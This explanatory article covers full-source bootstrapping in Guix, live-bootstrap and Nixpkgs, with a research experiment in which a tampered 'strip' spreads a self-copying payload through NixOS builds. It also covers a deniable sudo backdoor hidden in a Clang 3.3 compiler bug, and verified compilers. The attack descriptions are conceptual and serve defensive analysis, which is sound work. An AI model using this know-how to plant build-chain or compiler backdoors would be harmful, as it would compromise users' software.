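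Removing the Mes binaries took longest. In *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, Nieuwenhuizen (2021) announced the first working chain from hex0 to `hello`, a small demonstration program. He submitted the finished patches in May 2022, and Guix merged them in April 2023.

The last two rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because the 60 MiB for 2020 includes Guile and the 357 bytes for 2023 do not. With Guile included, the 2023 seed would be about 25 MiB, a tenth of the original. Guix's own announcement of the 357-byte seed points this out.

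### Can a binary count as source code?

hex0 is a program that turns hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its input is a text file like this fragment, whose instructions come from the documentation of live-bootstrap, a related project, on stikonas.eu:

```
39D3      ; compare two registers, ebx and edx
74 14     ; if they are equal, jump ahead 20 bytes
83EB 02   ; subtract 2 from ebx
```

hex0 ignores everything from a semicolon or a `#` to the end of the line. It reads the remaining digits in pairs and writes one byte for each pair, here 39, D3, 74, 14, 83, EB and 02.

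Unlike a C compiler, hex0 does not choose which instructions to output, so any two correct versions of it produce the same binary from the same source. Anyone can recover the source from the binary, except for the comments, by printing the bytes as hexadecimal digits.

The source of hex0 is in this notation too, so hex0 can compile itself. It is also possible to produce the binary without hex0, using two standard Unix tools. Guix's manual gives the command:

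```
sed 's/[;#].*$//g' hex0_x86.hex0 | xxd -r -p > hex0
```

`sed` deletes the comments, and `xxd` converts the digits into bytes. Because the text and binary are equivalent in this way, Guix treats the 357-byte file as source and calls the whole chain a full-source bootstrap.

Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Linux distribution NixOS, repeats part of this check in every build. Its build file labels the seed "untrusted" and requires the hex0 it produces to match the hash listed for the seed, so the seed has to reproduce itself exactly. Thompson's compiler would have passed such a test, but here a tester can also produce the file with `sed` and `xxd` on any computer, or work it out on paper.

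The comments could still be wrong, so a careful reader has to check in the processor's manual that 39 D3 compares those two registers, and then work out what the whole program does. By one estimate, posted to a mailing list hosted by LibrePlanet (2021), verifying the seeds by hand takes about two days, entering them into a machine by hand takes two hours, and rebuilding them with `sed` and `xxd` takes ten seconds.

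A backdoor would be hard to fit into hex0 unnoticed. Thompson's backdoor added 2,194 bytes to his compiler, which is about six times the size of hex0. The comparison is rough because his machine used different instructions, but any bytes in hex0 that do not help to read digits and write bytes would stand out.

The notation is the same for every processor whose instructions are sequences of eight-bit bytes, but the program has to differ. According to Guix's 2022 patches, the seed took 431 bytes on 64-bit PC processors and 526 on 64-bit ARM. Guix uses its 357-byte version for 32-bit PCs and runs the same version on 64-bit PCs, because they can also run 32-bit programs.

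### From hex digits to GCC

hex0 alone would be a miserable tool for writing a compiler. The chain therefore consists of many small programs, each of which makes the next one easier to write. Jeremiah Orians created the early part, up to M2-Planet, in a project called Stage0. The order below follows live-bootstrap's documentation on stikonas.eu and, from Mes onwards, Guix's announcement.

1. hex0 turns digits into bytes. The programmer has to work out the length of every jump, such as the 14 (20 in decimal) in the fragment above, and correct it after inserting an instruction in between.
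2. hex1 accepts labels of one character. The programmer marks a place in the program, and hex1 calculates the distance to it. Its source is in hex0's notation.
3. hex2 accepts longer labels and can also fill in absolute addresses, so it can serve as a simple linker.
4. M0 accepts definitions. Once the programmer has defined `POP_EAX` as 58, the name can stand in for the digits, and the source begins to look like ordinary assembly language.
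5. cc_x86 compiles a small part of the C language. Its source is in M0's assembly language.
6. M2-Planet compiles a larger part of C, and its own source is simple enough for cc_x86. It then compiles itself again, along with a better linker (the final hex2) and a better assembler (M1).
7. GNU Mes is a Scheme interpreter of about 5,000 lines of simple C, which M2-Planet can compile. It runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme that handles much more of the language.
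8. tcc, the Tiny C Compiler, is a practical C compiler. MesCC cannot compile its official source, so Guix uses version 0.9.26 with about 30 patches, followed by version 0.9.27.
9. GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, is old and simple enough for tcc to build. Guix adds GNU's assembler, linker and C library in similarly old versions.
10. GCC 4.9.4 comes next, after some intermediate steps, and from there Guix builds its current GCC in the usual way.

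This list omits a few helpers, including `catm`, which joins files together, and `kaem`, which runs a list of commands in order.

The last steps of the bootstrap are complicated because newer versions of GCC and the GNU C library require more software to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, so the chain has to pass through an older GCC that is written in C but can compile C++. The GNU C library has needed Python since version 2.28, released in 2018, so the bootstrap also has to build Python before it can build a current version of the library.

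Guix's 2020 announcement gives a smaller example. At the time, the bootstrap used version 1.18 of `sed`, from 1993. Versions after 4.2.2 were released only as `xz` files. Unpacking them required `xz`, building `xz` required a fairly recent GCC, and building that GCC required `sed`. Nieuwenhuizen explained the problem to the maintainers of `sed` and of GNU's core utilities, and both agreed to publish files in the older gzip format again. Guix could not change past releases, and expects most versions of the core utilities from 2011 to 2019 to be useless for bootstrapping.

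When Guix merged the full-source bootstrap, its graph of more than 22,000 packages started from hex0 on PCs. Nieuwenhuizen and his co-workers believed that nobody had achieved this since the birth of Unix. The hex0 starting point applies to the toolchain at the root of the graph. Other binaries may still appear above it, because a language whose compiler nobody can build from source needs a binary of its own.

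### What the 357 bytes leave out

The largest item that Guix leaves out of its seed count is the 25 MiB Guile binary, which unpacks the source files, starts each program in the chain and puts the results in place. Nieuwenhuizen argues that it is not a seed because none of it goes into anything Guix builds and any other driver could do the same job.

Guile does not compile anything, as he says, but a program can insert a backdoor without compiling code. SUNSPOT, the tool used against SolarWinds, only swapped a source file while a build was running. A tampered Guile could do the same. The second part of his argument is stronger, because a tester can run the same steps with a different driver and compare the results bit for bit. The Mes builds on three distributions tested one link of the chain this way.

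In 2023, the developers were making Mes more compatible with Guile so that it could run the Gash shell. Even if this worked, Guix would still need Guile to unpack archives and drive the build. In January 2025, Guix's manual still described the shell and utilities as Guile programs.

The build script in Guix's 2022 patches begins by running a second seed, `kaem-optional-seed`, a tiny prebuilt shell that starts the other programs. It is "optional" because another shell could take its place. It has a source in hex0's notation, and the chain can rebuild it, so it is as easy to check as hex0. But anyone who wants to check all the prebuilt code has to read this file too.

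Every program in the chain runs on an operating system kernel, and the kernel runs on a processor and firmware that nobody in the project built. Guix took the Linux kernel as given in 2023, and its announcement left that as an open question. live-bootstrap now has a solution for the kernel, but not for the hardware.

The 2023 chain worked only on PC processors. RISC-V, a newer processor family, was difficult to add because GCC 2.95.3 does not support it. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore had to copy RISC-V support from a recent tcc into the older, patched tcc, in addition to the work on GCC 4.6.5. Others improved MesCC so that it could compile GCC 4.6.5 directly. In January 2025, the manual still listed support for ARM and for the Hurd, GNU's own kernel, as work in progress.

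These gaps limit a Hacker News commenter's argument from September 2026 that bootstrap builds are immune to the attack by definition, because a build that uses a tampered binary is not a bootstrap. This definition does not help users, who need to know whether the binaries used in a build, such as Guile and the kernel, were tampered with.

### A bootstrap that brings its own kernel

live-bootstrap does not need an existing operating system. Its documentation on stikonas.eu describes these steps:

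1. The computer starts a tiny binary, `builder-hex0-x86-stage1`, directly from a disk.
2. This program builds a small kernel, `builder-hex0-x86-stage2`, from source in hex0's notation, and runs it. The kernel includes a simple shell, a hex0 compiler and a command for loading files into memory.
3. On this kernel, the chain builds the hex0 and `kaem` seeds from their source, then the Stage0 programs, Mes and tcc.
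4. tcc makes it possible to build Fiwix, a small Unix-like kernel. Fiwix replaces the first kernel and runs the next part of the chain.
5. Once the compilers can handle it, live-bootstrap builds Linux, and Fiwix hands the machine over to it.

live-bootstrap therefore removes both the kernel and Guile from the list of things that a user has to trust without checking. What remains is the boot seed, the hardware with its firmware, and whatever machine wrote the files to the disk.

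Building a system this way takes a long and awkward series of steps. Andrius Štikonas, one of the developers, wrote in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024) that the path "works but is quite convoluted", and partly blamed an overly complex build system. The chain also produces a 32-bit system, while most PCs now run 64-bit ones.

A bachelor's thesis by a student who uses the name nzbr shows how to get from there to a complete distribution. The slides of nzbr's *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* divide the work into an outer and an inner bootstrap. The outer one extends live-bootstrap to build Nix, the program that builds NixOS packages. The inner one uses Nix to build a compiler from a small seed, and then NixOS. In between, nzbr has to build a 32-bit Nix, start a 64-bit Linux kernel and replace Nix with a 64-bit version.

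In a thread of the same title on NixOS Discourse, one reader reported running the chain in a virtual machine and reaching a working Linux system, but the next step failed because a package the build had just produced did not have the expected hash. nzbr explained that a new download address for the Nixpkgs source had changed the hash, and had already corrected the mistake. The reader's second try got further but could not reach the site that holds the hex0 seed. Neither problem came from the compilers, but they show that live-bootstrap's approach, at least in this extended form, still takes patience to repeat.

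### The new seed in Nixpkgs

NixOS previously relied on a 130 MB set of prebuilt tools, according to a thread on NixOS Discourse. Malka and colleagues carried out their experimental attack on a set of this kind. On 28 January 2026, the project merged change number 479322, which replaced the tools on PC processors with a chain that starts from hex0 and, like Guix's, runs through GNU Mes.

That evening, one of the developers listed what the build still needed besides source code, in a chat that NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) records:

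- PC hardware and its firmware
- a running Linux kernel
- a program that does the work of Nix
- the Stage0 seed

The developer added that live-bootstrap could supply the kernel and Nix, as in nzbr's thesis.

The exact size of the new seed is uncertain. The commonly repeated figure of 181 bytes comes from a Hacker News commenter who cited change 479322. A comment in the Nixpkgs source, since deleted, gave 256 bytes and called the seed the only precompiled binary in the chain. The seed comes from the same Stage0 file that was 357 bytes when Guix adopted it, so Orians's project had already shortened it once, and 181 bytes may be the size of a still newer version. Either way, the seed is smaller than Guix's was in 2023.

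| | Guix, 2023 | live-bootstrap | Nixpkgs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 357 bytes | a tiny program that starts without an operating system | 256 or 181 bytes |
| What runs the steps | Guile | the chain's own kernels and shells | Nix |
| Kernel | the user's existing one | built along the way | the user's existing one |
| Processors | 32- and 64-bit PCs | 32-bit PCs | 32- and 64-bit PCs |

Builds for other processors still start from large prebuilt tools. The files defining these tools give build dates of 23 January 2026 for 64-bit ARM, in a change by Tristan Ross, and 24 February 2026 for RISC-V, in Nixpkgs. A developer on the NixOS forum called the work on small seeds for both "very experimental".

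Several languages also keep their own seeds, even on PCs. In the January chat, NixOS developers confirmed that Rust and Go still start from downloaded binaries. mrustc, the partial Rust compiler in C++, had reached Rust 1.74.0, so a full chain would have needed to build about 20 more versions to reach the newest. For Go, somebody had proposed a chain from source that would grow by about one version a year. One developer worried that such chains would grow indefinitely, which matters because NixOS may have to rebuild everything that depends on a compiler whenever it changes.

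### Does anybody read the whole chain?

A person can read hex0 in a couple of days, but hex0 cannot do much. The programs that matter to an attacker are larger and come later in the bootstrap chain. Mes has 5,000 lines of C, plus a C compiler in Scheme, and GCC has millions of lines. No one has read all of this code, so critics can fairly ask what a user gains from being able to read the first 357 bytes.

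One benefit of a full-source bootstrap is that any backdoor in the finished compiler must come from a source file that somebody can open, provided the driver, the kernel and the hardware are sound. In a trusting-trust attack, the backdoor can be absent from the compiler's source. The hashes in the recipes ensure that everybody gets the same files, so different people can read different parts, even years later.

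An attack from the bottom of the chain would also be extremely hard. A backdoor in hex0 would have to pass through hex1, hex2, M0, cc_x86, M2-Planet and Mes, which have different sources in several languages, before reaching GCC. At every step it would have to recognise the next program and insert a payload that still worked. Many of the sources higher up are old, and anyone who tampered with GCC 2.95.3 in 2001 would have had to predict that someone would use it to build the compilers of the 2020s.

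This reply is weaker for the newer parts. For example, the 30 or so patches to tcc come from a small group, and the entire toolchain depends on them. In Guix's 2022 patches, the seeds and the Stage0 source came from Nieuwenhuizen's own web page. A hash guarantees that a file has not changed since he posted it, but somebody still has to read the file.

Nor does a bootstrap protect anyone from malicious source. It would have built the backdoored release of `xz` as faithfully as any other program.

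The size of the seed can also distract from how much reading the whole chain requires. A programmer who reviewed live-bootstrap wrote on Hacker News that he had designed an alternative with a slightly larger seed, fewer steps and perhaps better documentation. If the goal is a chain that people will read, that design may help more than removing another hundred bytes from hex0. Štikonas's remark about the convoluted path supports this.

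### Why not start from an old compiler?

Another commenter on Hacker News rejected the whole effort, writing that the world has "tons and tons of backups" of clean Linux discs and compilers. The commenter dismissed the idea that we might lose the ability to get a clean system as a fairy tale told by people who promote bootstrappable builds.

The commenter is probably right that clean compilers survive. Wheeler also recommends old compilers for DDC. Someone who distrusts today's GCC could install a Linux distribution from a 1990s disc and work forward from there, which would be quicker than starting from hex0.

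However, nobody has checked that those old binaries are clean, though their age makes a relevant backdoor unlikely.

An old compiler also saves less work than it seems to, because it replaces only the bottom of the chain, from hex0 to tcc, which has the least code to read. From GCC 2.95.3 on, the user faces the same C++ and Python requirements as Guix, and the same releases that only newer tools can unpack. There are also no old discs for a new processor family such as RISC-V. A user could build a RISC-V compiler on an old PC, but would have to find a version of GCC that supports RISC-V and that the old compiler can build.

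According to the LibrePlanet message, a hex0 program can run under DOS or with no operating system at all, so a tester could convert the seed's source into bytes on a machine from the 1980s and compare the result with the file that Guix or Nixpkgs distributes. A tester could also check the top of the chain by running DDC on a GCC built from hex0, with a compiler from an old disc as the trusted compiler.

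## Can a build tool other than the compiler carry the backdoor?

NixOS formerly started its bootstrap from prebuilt tools that included `strip`, which makes finished binaries smaller by removing parts that are not needed to run them, such as function names. In July 2026, Malka, Sharma, Monperrus, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann reported an experiment in which a tampered `strip` acted like Thompson's compiler. It put a payload into almost every program in a Linux installer and into each later version of itself, although all the source code was clean and the compiler worked correctly.

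### How one strip marks the next

Thompson's compiler altered a program while translating it. `strip` modifies a program after the compiler and linker have finished, without reading its source. NixOS runs `strip` near the end of almost every package's build, so rewriting new binaries is part of its normal use.

The researchers added a payload to the genuine `strip`. The payload runs first, then lets the program do its normal work. It prints a fixed line of text, which stands in for whatever a real attacker would do. If the program that contains it is called `strip`, the payload also copies itself into the binaries that `strip` processes. It prints nothing while NixOS is building packages, because unexpected output could make a package's own tests fail.

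The bootstrap then spreads the payload:

1. NixOS starts from a seed that contains the tampered `strip`.
2. It compiles a new `strip` from clean source. The file that the compiler and linker produce is clean.
3. The build runs the old `strip` on the new one, and the payload copies itself across.
4. The next stage uses the new `strip`, which does the same to its own replacement.
5. The last `strip` in this line becomes part of the standard environment, the set of tools with which NixOS builds all its other packages.

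As before, c(s, b) stands for source s compiled by compiler b. Let r(f, t) be the file that results when the `strip` binary t processes file f. If g is the source of `strip`, k a sound compiler and t\* the tampered `strip`, the next version is

r(c(g, k), t\*).

The inner part, c(g, k), is clean. The payload comes only from t\*, so reading g will not reveal it and replacing k with another compiler will not remove it.

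NixOS keeps a list of the other packages each package needs to run. The finished environment also no longer refers to the seed, so examining that list would not lead anyone back to the file where the tampering began.

Malka and colleagues compared their `strip` with Thompson's compiler role by role:

| Role | Thompson's compiler | The tampered `strip` |
|---|---|---|
| Normal job | compiles source | strips finished binaries |
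| Trigger for copying itself | lines in the compiler's source | the name of the program that contains the payload |
| How the payload gets in | the compiler generates code for it | the payload rewrites the binary |
| How it reaches the next version | the compiler compiles the compiler | `strip` strips `strip` |

The different trigger makes this backdoor harder to break than Thompson's, which a programmer at Bell Labs could have broken by renaming one function in the compiler's source. The payload in `strip` does not depend on the source, so it could survive even a complete rewrite of `strip`, provided that the new program kept the name, the old one processed it, and the payload could handle the new file. A change to the binary format would be more likely to stop it.

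The payload can also reach more programs. Thompson's compiler could alter only what it compiled, while `strip` handles binaries from many compilers.

### The experiment on a complete installer

Malka and colleagues used a version of Nixpkgs for 64-bit PC processors that still started from prebuilt tools. They put the tampered `strip` into the seed and built NixOS's graphical installer, a disk image with a full desktop. They checked whether any package failed to build, started the finished programs to see which printed the marker, and ran the distribution's functional tests.

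The installer built without failures. It contained 1,199 package outputs (NixOS can divide one package into several outputs) totaling 6.16 GB. Of its 3,799 programs, 3,791 could run from the command line, and 3,790 of those printed the marker. Firefox did not, because its recipe turns stripping off. The marked programs included `sudo`, which gives users administrator rights, the version-control program Git, and programs written in Rust and Go.

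The functional tests started NixOS in a virtual machine, operated its graphical applications and installed the system from scratch. All passed. Such tests check whether programs work correctly, so they are unlikely to detect a payload that doesn't disrupt normal operation.

The researchers made the payload easy to find. It printed a message, had a recognisable label in the file and infected everything so that they could measure its reach. The experiment therefore shows how far such a payload can spread, but not how long a hidden one would go undetected.

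It also covers only one distribution. Others bootstrap differently and may not run `strip` by default. The prototype does not work on other processors, although Malka and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the prototype, not the method.

The attacker must also be able to replace a file in the seed. According to NixOS's instructions for maintainers, the project's build service, Hydra, builds the archives of prebuilt tools, and maintainers then follow a procedure to update the seed. Anyone who could interfere with this process to replace `strip` could also tamper with the compiler in the same seed, so choosing `strip` does not make it easier to gain access to the seed. It helps the attacker later, if a careful user replaces or checks the compiler but assumes that the other tools are harmless.

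A tampered seed might also affect the seed that replaces it. The file for the RISC-V seed in Nixpkgs names the version of Nixpkgs from which Hydra built it, so new seeds come from the distribution's own builds. Malka and colleagues did not test whether their payload would carry over to a new seed.

### Which other tools could do it?

Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry the backdoor:

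1. The bootstrap trusts the tool before building it from source, so it starts out as a prebuilt binary.
2. An earlier copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
3. The modified copy does the same job in later builds.

A search of the standard phases of a Nixpkgs build found close to forty programs that the phases call by name. It did not cover commands that individual packages call from their own build files.

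| Tool | Its job in the build | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| `strip` | removes unneeded data from binaries | yes |
| `patchelf` | corrects the paths where binaries look for libraries | yes |
| `install`, `cp` | copy finished binaries into place | plausibly, depending on the package |
| `make` | runs the build commands | only the first |
| `sed`, `grep`, `patch` | search or edit text | only the first |
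| `tar`, `gzip`, `xz` | unpack archives | only the first |

`patchelf` is as good a candidate as `strip`, because when NixOS rebuilds it, an earlier copy modifies the new one. `install` and `cp` don't normally change the files they copy, but a backdoored version could. The package that contains `install` uses an earlier `install` to put the new one in place. The researchers call these two only plausible carriers, because the commands used to copy files depend on the package. They built a working attack only for `strip`.

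The last three rows understate the risk, because Malka and colleagues judged each tool by its usual task, and a tampered tool can do other things. A tampered `tar` could alter the source of the next `tar` while unpacking it. `make` runs the commands that build the next `make` and could add one of its own. SUNSPOT, the malware used against SolarWinds, was not part of the build but still swapped a source file at the right moment. Such attacks would be more fragile, since a payload that edits source has to recognise the right lines, as Thompson's did. The conditions are therefore better at identifying the easiest carriers than at ruling out the others.

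### Does diverse double-compiling miss it?

Malka and colleagues argue that DDC would not detect their attack because DDC replaces the compiler but not `strip`. The same tampered `strip` then processes both of the binaries being compared, so its changes don't show up as a difference.

The notation confirms this for a tester who runs DDC on a compiler without leaving the infected system. The compiler under test, its parent and the two stages have all passed through t\*:

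- cA = r(c(sA, cP), t\*)
- stage1 = r(c(sP, cT), t\*)
- stage2 = r(c(sA, stage1), t\*)

Neither cP nor stage1 is called `strip`, so the payload inside them does not affect how they compile code, and both translate sA into the same file. The tampered `strip` then adds the same payload to each copy, so stage2 matches cA and the check passes.

This does not contradict Wheeler's proofs, which assume that no tool used in the check has a trigger that affects the result. The tester in this example broke that assumption. A commenter in the Hacker News thread about the experiment similarly objected that Wheeler's method can vary the operating system and even the hardware, as well as the compiler.

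Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can check more than the compiler. In his dissertation, Wheeler tells testers who distrust the surrounding system to redefine "compiler" as all the components they want to check, which may include all the software on the machine, and then to run DDC on a different system that they trust. The security researcher Gadi Evron later remarked that the problem extends well beyond compilers. Wheeler replied on a mailing list in November 2009 that the word "compiler" could reasonably cover a whole operating system, if the tester had all of its source, another compiler able to compile it, and enough time.

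The same logic can be applied to `strip`. This procedure follows from the definitions, and nobody is known to have run it on NixOS:

1. On an unrelated system, compile g, the source of `strip`, with a trusted compiler, and leave the result unstripped. Call it t₁. Stripping does not change what a program does, so t₁ behaves as g specifies.
2. Rebuild the distribution's compiler from source by way of the trusted compiler, as in ordinary DDC, and use t₁ wherever the build calls for `strip`. Call the result k₂.
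3. Compile g with k₂ and process the new file with t₁. This gives t₂ = r(c(g, k₂), t₁).
4. Compare t₂ with the distribution's own `strip`, bit for bit.

If the distribution's `strip` is clean, the files should match. If it is t\*, it contains a payload that t₂ lacks, and the check fails. The commenter proposes rebuilding the package that contains `strip` and using a second, unrelated `strip`. The commenter doesn't mention rebuilding the compiler, but without that step the files would differ even on a clean system.

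The assembler, linker and libraries need the same treatment. The tester must also reproduce the file paths that end up in the binaries, as Wheeler did for GCC. This is harder on NixOS, which normally names each package's directory after a hash of everything that went into its build, including the seed.

Malka and colleagues have a better case if they mean DDC as people have practised it. In his GCC run, Wheeler trusted the assembler, linker and archiver, and wrote that covering them was "merely a matter of additional effort". In his tcc run, he checked only the compiler and its library. The Mes builds came closer to a varied environment because participants used three distributions. A backdoor in one distribution's tools would have produced a different hash if it had altered the final file.

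Wheeler's phrase also understates the extra work. He took a long time to find one library that GCC's build failed to recompile, and a NixOS build calls dozens of tools.

Following one of Wheeler's practical tips could hide an attack like this one. Some Linux distributions run a program called `prelink`, which rewrites installed binaries so that they start faster. He advises comparing the files before `prelink` has changed them. That is sensible for checking a compiler, but it leaves `prelink` unchecked, and users run the rewritten files. His warning not to let a suspect system copy its own files for the check is useful here, because `cp` is also a plausible carrier.

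Malka and colleagues are right that everyone who rebuilds a package from the same seed gets the same payload, just as with a tampered compiler, so reproducible builds would not reveal it. Signed records that each build step ran as planned would not reveal it either, because the steps did run as planned.

### Does a small seed keep the tool out?

Malka and colleagues write that a tool such as `strip` can sustain the attack even if the compiler seed shrinks to a few hundred bytes, as long as the rebuild uses a tampered copy of the tool. A critic on Hacker News calls this a tautology, since the attack obviously continues if the rebuild uses a tampered file. In the critic's view, the point of a small seed is that the rebuild uses no such file.

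The critic is right about a bootstrap in which every tool is built from source. NixOS had switched to such a chain on PC processors by the time the experiment appeared. The first `strip` in the new chain is built from source, and no older copy from an archive processes it. However, Nix and the kernel are still prebuilt, and either could alter a binary.

The prototype runs only on 64-bit PCs, where NixOS no longer uses the kind of seed it needs. NixOS still uses prebuilt tools on ARM and RISC-V, and an attacker could probably adapt the prototype to those processors, so the experiment remains a good reason to finish the small seeds for them.

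The researchers' warning applies to a project that replaces only its compiler. Guix was in a similar position between the first two reductions of its seed, which no longer contained GCC but still contained prebuilt file utilities, the group that includes `cp` and `install`. The NixOS experiment suggests that those utilities deserved nearly as much attention as the compiler.

### Is the attack new?

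Malka and colleagues write that people widely regard the trusting-trust attack as a threat specific to compilers. Critics replied that Thompson had already said otherwise. In his lecture, Thompson wrote that he could have picked "any program-handling program". Wheeler called assemblers and loaders excellent places for a trigger. Malka and colleagues themselves cite a 2004 talk by David Maynor that extended the threat to build tools in general.

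The idea is therefore old, and the opening claim is about what people commonly believe, which the paper does not measure. The experiment adds a working case in a real distribution, using a tool with a much simpler job than an assembler's. Before it, someone could agree with Thompson in principle and still assume that a program like `strip` was too limited to keep the attack going, but that assumption is no longer reasonable.

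Adding code to a finished binary is a decades-old method, as the researchers acknowledge. Others on Hacker News dismissed the payload as an ordinary virus that infects program files, and a weak one because only `strip` can spread it. That limit does not weaken the attack in this setting, because the rebuild itself runs the infected program and carries the payload into the new version. An ordinary virus needs somebody to run an infected program and can die out when developers rebuild everything from clean source.

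One commenter also argued that malware running in the background on the build machine could do the same with less trouble, infecting everything built there. But moving the build to a clean computer would avoid such malware and not the tampered `strip`, which comes with the seed.

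## What must still be trusted once a binary is known to match its source?

If a compiler passes DDC, or somebody has rebuilt it from a seed small enough to read, its binary does what its source specifies, provided the assumptions behind the check hold. This rules out the trusting-trust attack, which depends on the binary doing something its source doesn't specify.

A program whose binary matches its source may still be unsafe. Reviewers can miss something harmful in the source. A compiler that matches its own source can still mistranslate other programs if that source has a bug. Every program also runs on a kernel, firmware and a processor, which can interfere with it even if all its bytes are right.

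### Harmful source that looks harmless

An attacker can write harmful code that reviewers read and misunderstand, instead of hiding it in build files as in the `xz` attack. In C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one. So `if (user == 0)` tests whether the user's number is 0, which on Unix means the administrator, while `if (user = 0)` changes the number to 0. A tired reviewer can easily mistake one for the other.

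Wheeler calls such code "maliciously misleading" and cites programming contests in which people wrote it. He thinks simple measures counter many of the known tricks. Reformatting the source before anyone reads it exposes text that only looks like a comment, or code indented so far that an editor does not show it. Other tools can flag confusing constructs such as the single equals sign. Defenders could also keep some search tools secret so that attackers cannot test their code against them.

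He adds that a self-copying compiler backdoor takes subtle programming, so its author would find it hard to pass off as a mistake. That is reassuring for compilers, but less so for programs like `login`, where one wrong character may be enough to create a backdoor.

### Turning a compiler bug into a backdoor

Reading the source does not help if the source is correct and the compiler mistranslates it. In 2015 Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr, in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs*, built a backdoor this way. Their target was `sudo`, which gives selected users administrator rights, on machines that use version 3.3 of the C compiler Clang. Somebody else had already found that this version mistranslates a line like the following:

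```
if (5 % (3 * x) + 2 != 4) abort();
```

The % operator gives the remainder of a division. If x is 1, then 5 % 3 is 2, and adding 2 gives 4, so the program should continue. Clang 3.3 calculated the result incorrectly, and the program aborted.

`sudo` goes through a list of permissions and skips every entry that does not match the user. Bauer and colleagues changed that step under the pretext of improving the debugging messages. In outline, it went from this

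```
if (user does not match)
    skip this entry
```

to this:

```
if (5 % (3 * d) + 2 has the expected value, and user does not match)
    print a message and skip this entry
```

Under the rules of C, the added condition is always true here, so the new code skips the same entries as the old code. In a `sudo` compiled with Clang 3.3, the condition is false, so the program skips no entries and any user can become the administrator. Bauer and colleagues hid the formula behind two layers of abbreviations and added a comment that described it as a hash function.

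The altered `sudo` compiled without warnings and passed all its tests, but it gave an administrator's prompt to a user who was not on the list of authorized users. When rebuilt with GCC or a later Clang, the program denied the same user access. A formal verification tool proved that the original and altered source were equivalent. Thompson had warned that source-level verification would not protect anyone from untrusted code, and this proof, though correct, did not prevent the backdoor in the compiled program.

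DDC does not find this backdoor either. Let q be the altered source of `sudo`, and let k and k′ be two binaries of Clang 3.3 that different compilers built from the same source. If both correspond to that source and Clang is deterministic, then

c(q, k) = c(q, k′),

because both binaries do the sum as Clang's source specifies, which is wrongly. The backdoor is in both copies of `sudo`. Clang passes the check, `sudo` has a reproducible build, and a full-source bootstrap that went through Clang 3.3 would reproduce the backdoor too.

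The method suits an attacker who wants to avoid blame. An occasional contributor can submit the change, and if somebody finds the problem, the compiler is to blame. The backdoor disappears when people stop using the faulty compiler version. Compiler bugs are also plentiful. GCC had about 3,200 open bugs of the higher priorities at the time, although many of them do not lead to wrong code.

The attacker still has to get odd-looking code past a reviewer. Bauer and colleagues hoped that a review would reject their patch, but expected that a patient campaign across many projects would sometimes succeed. Their backdoor also opens `sudo` to everyone, so anyone who tested it with the targeted compiler would probably notice. Regehr wrote in a blog post, *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, that he did not know whether anyone was using the method, but that it would be in his toolbox if he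 worked for the offensive side of a security service. David (2018) made a similar proposal in *How a simple bug in ML compiler could be exploited for backdoors?* and remarked that developers who find a bug assume the fault is in the code, not the compiler.

One defence is to run several versions of a program, each built with a different compiler, and compare their behaviour. Cadar, Pina and Regehr defeated the `sudo` backdoor this way, using a system called Varan. The defence works as long as the compilers do not share the bug. Bauer and colleagues recommended a more drastic remedy, a compiler proved correct.

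### What a verified compiler proves

The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. CompCert's correctness proof, as described in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), covers C programs that never do anything whose result the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If CompCert succeeds in compiling such a program, the assembly code behaves as the source does, as far as an outside observer can tell.

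The formula in `sudo` has a defined value, so the theorem rules out Clang's mistake, but it does not protect a program that itself reads past the end of an array.

A compiler can translate a program correctly and still make it less secure. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. Because the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the overwrite. The program's visible behaviour stays the same, but the password remains in memory, where an intruder could find it. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues studied security bugs that "correct" compilers introduce in ways like this, and noted that compiler developers and users often disagree about who is at fault.

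### The unproved tools around CompCert

The binary that people run is some way from the program that Coq checked:

1. Coq checks the proof about the compiler, which at this stage is a set of functions in Coq's own language.
2. Coq's extractor strips out the proofs and writes the functions as source code in OCaml.
3. The OCaml compiler turns this source, together with some handwritten OCaml, into the CompCert binary.
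4. CompCert translates a C program into assembly language, and an ordinary assembler and linker, such as GCC's, produce the final binary.

CompCert's correctness theorem is about the compiler functions written in Coq. Users run a binary that the OCaml compiler builds from the extracted OCaml source, and a tampered OCaml compiler could add a payload that the proof does not cover. A tampered assembler or linker could do the same to the programs that CompCert compiles. Camlboot's check of OCaml 4.07.1 supports the assumption that the OCaml compiler binary is untampered for that version.

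In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) listed the extractor and the OCaml compiler among the things a user still has to trust, along with Coq and the formal descriptions of the two languages. He hoped that a verified compiler for the extracted code would one day remove the need to trust the extractor and the OCaml compiler. Part of this now exists. According to *Misquoted No More* (2026), a paper on extracting programs securely from the proof-oriented language F\*, there is a verified compiler from Coq's language to an intermediate language of OCaml, but the route from F\* to OCaml is still unverified.

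Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the errors that people had found in CompCert and its variants. None was in the proved parts, and most were in the last, unproved stage, where handwritten code expands and prints the instructions. One variant printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. An error in the code that copies blocks of memory made CompCert silently produce wrong programs on four families of processors. Monniaux and Boulmé found no errors that came from the extractor, and they suggested that academics give it more attention than it deserves.

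Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, consider it unlikely that OCaml has a bug that shows up only when CompCert runs and then silently produces wrong code that the assembler still accepts. This is sound reasoning about accidents, since such a bug would be an extraordinary coincidence. But the ranking of risks changes when there is an attacker, who could target one program deliberately, as Thompson's compiler did with `login`.

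The unproved part is getting smaller. Framatome, which makes control systems for nuclear power stations, uses CompCert to compile software that shuts reactors down. Engineers draw a diagram, one program turns it into C, and a second program checks the C before CompCert compiles it. The two programs share no source code because, as with the compilers in DDC, a shared fault could hide an error.

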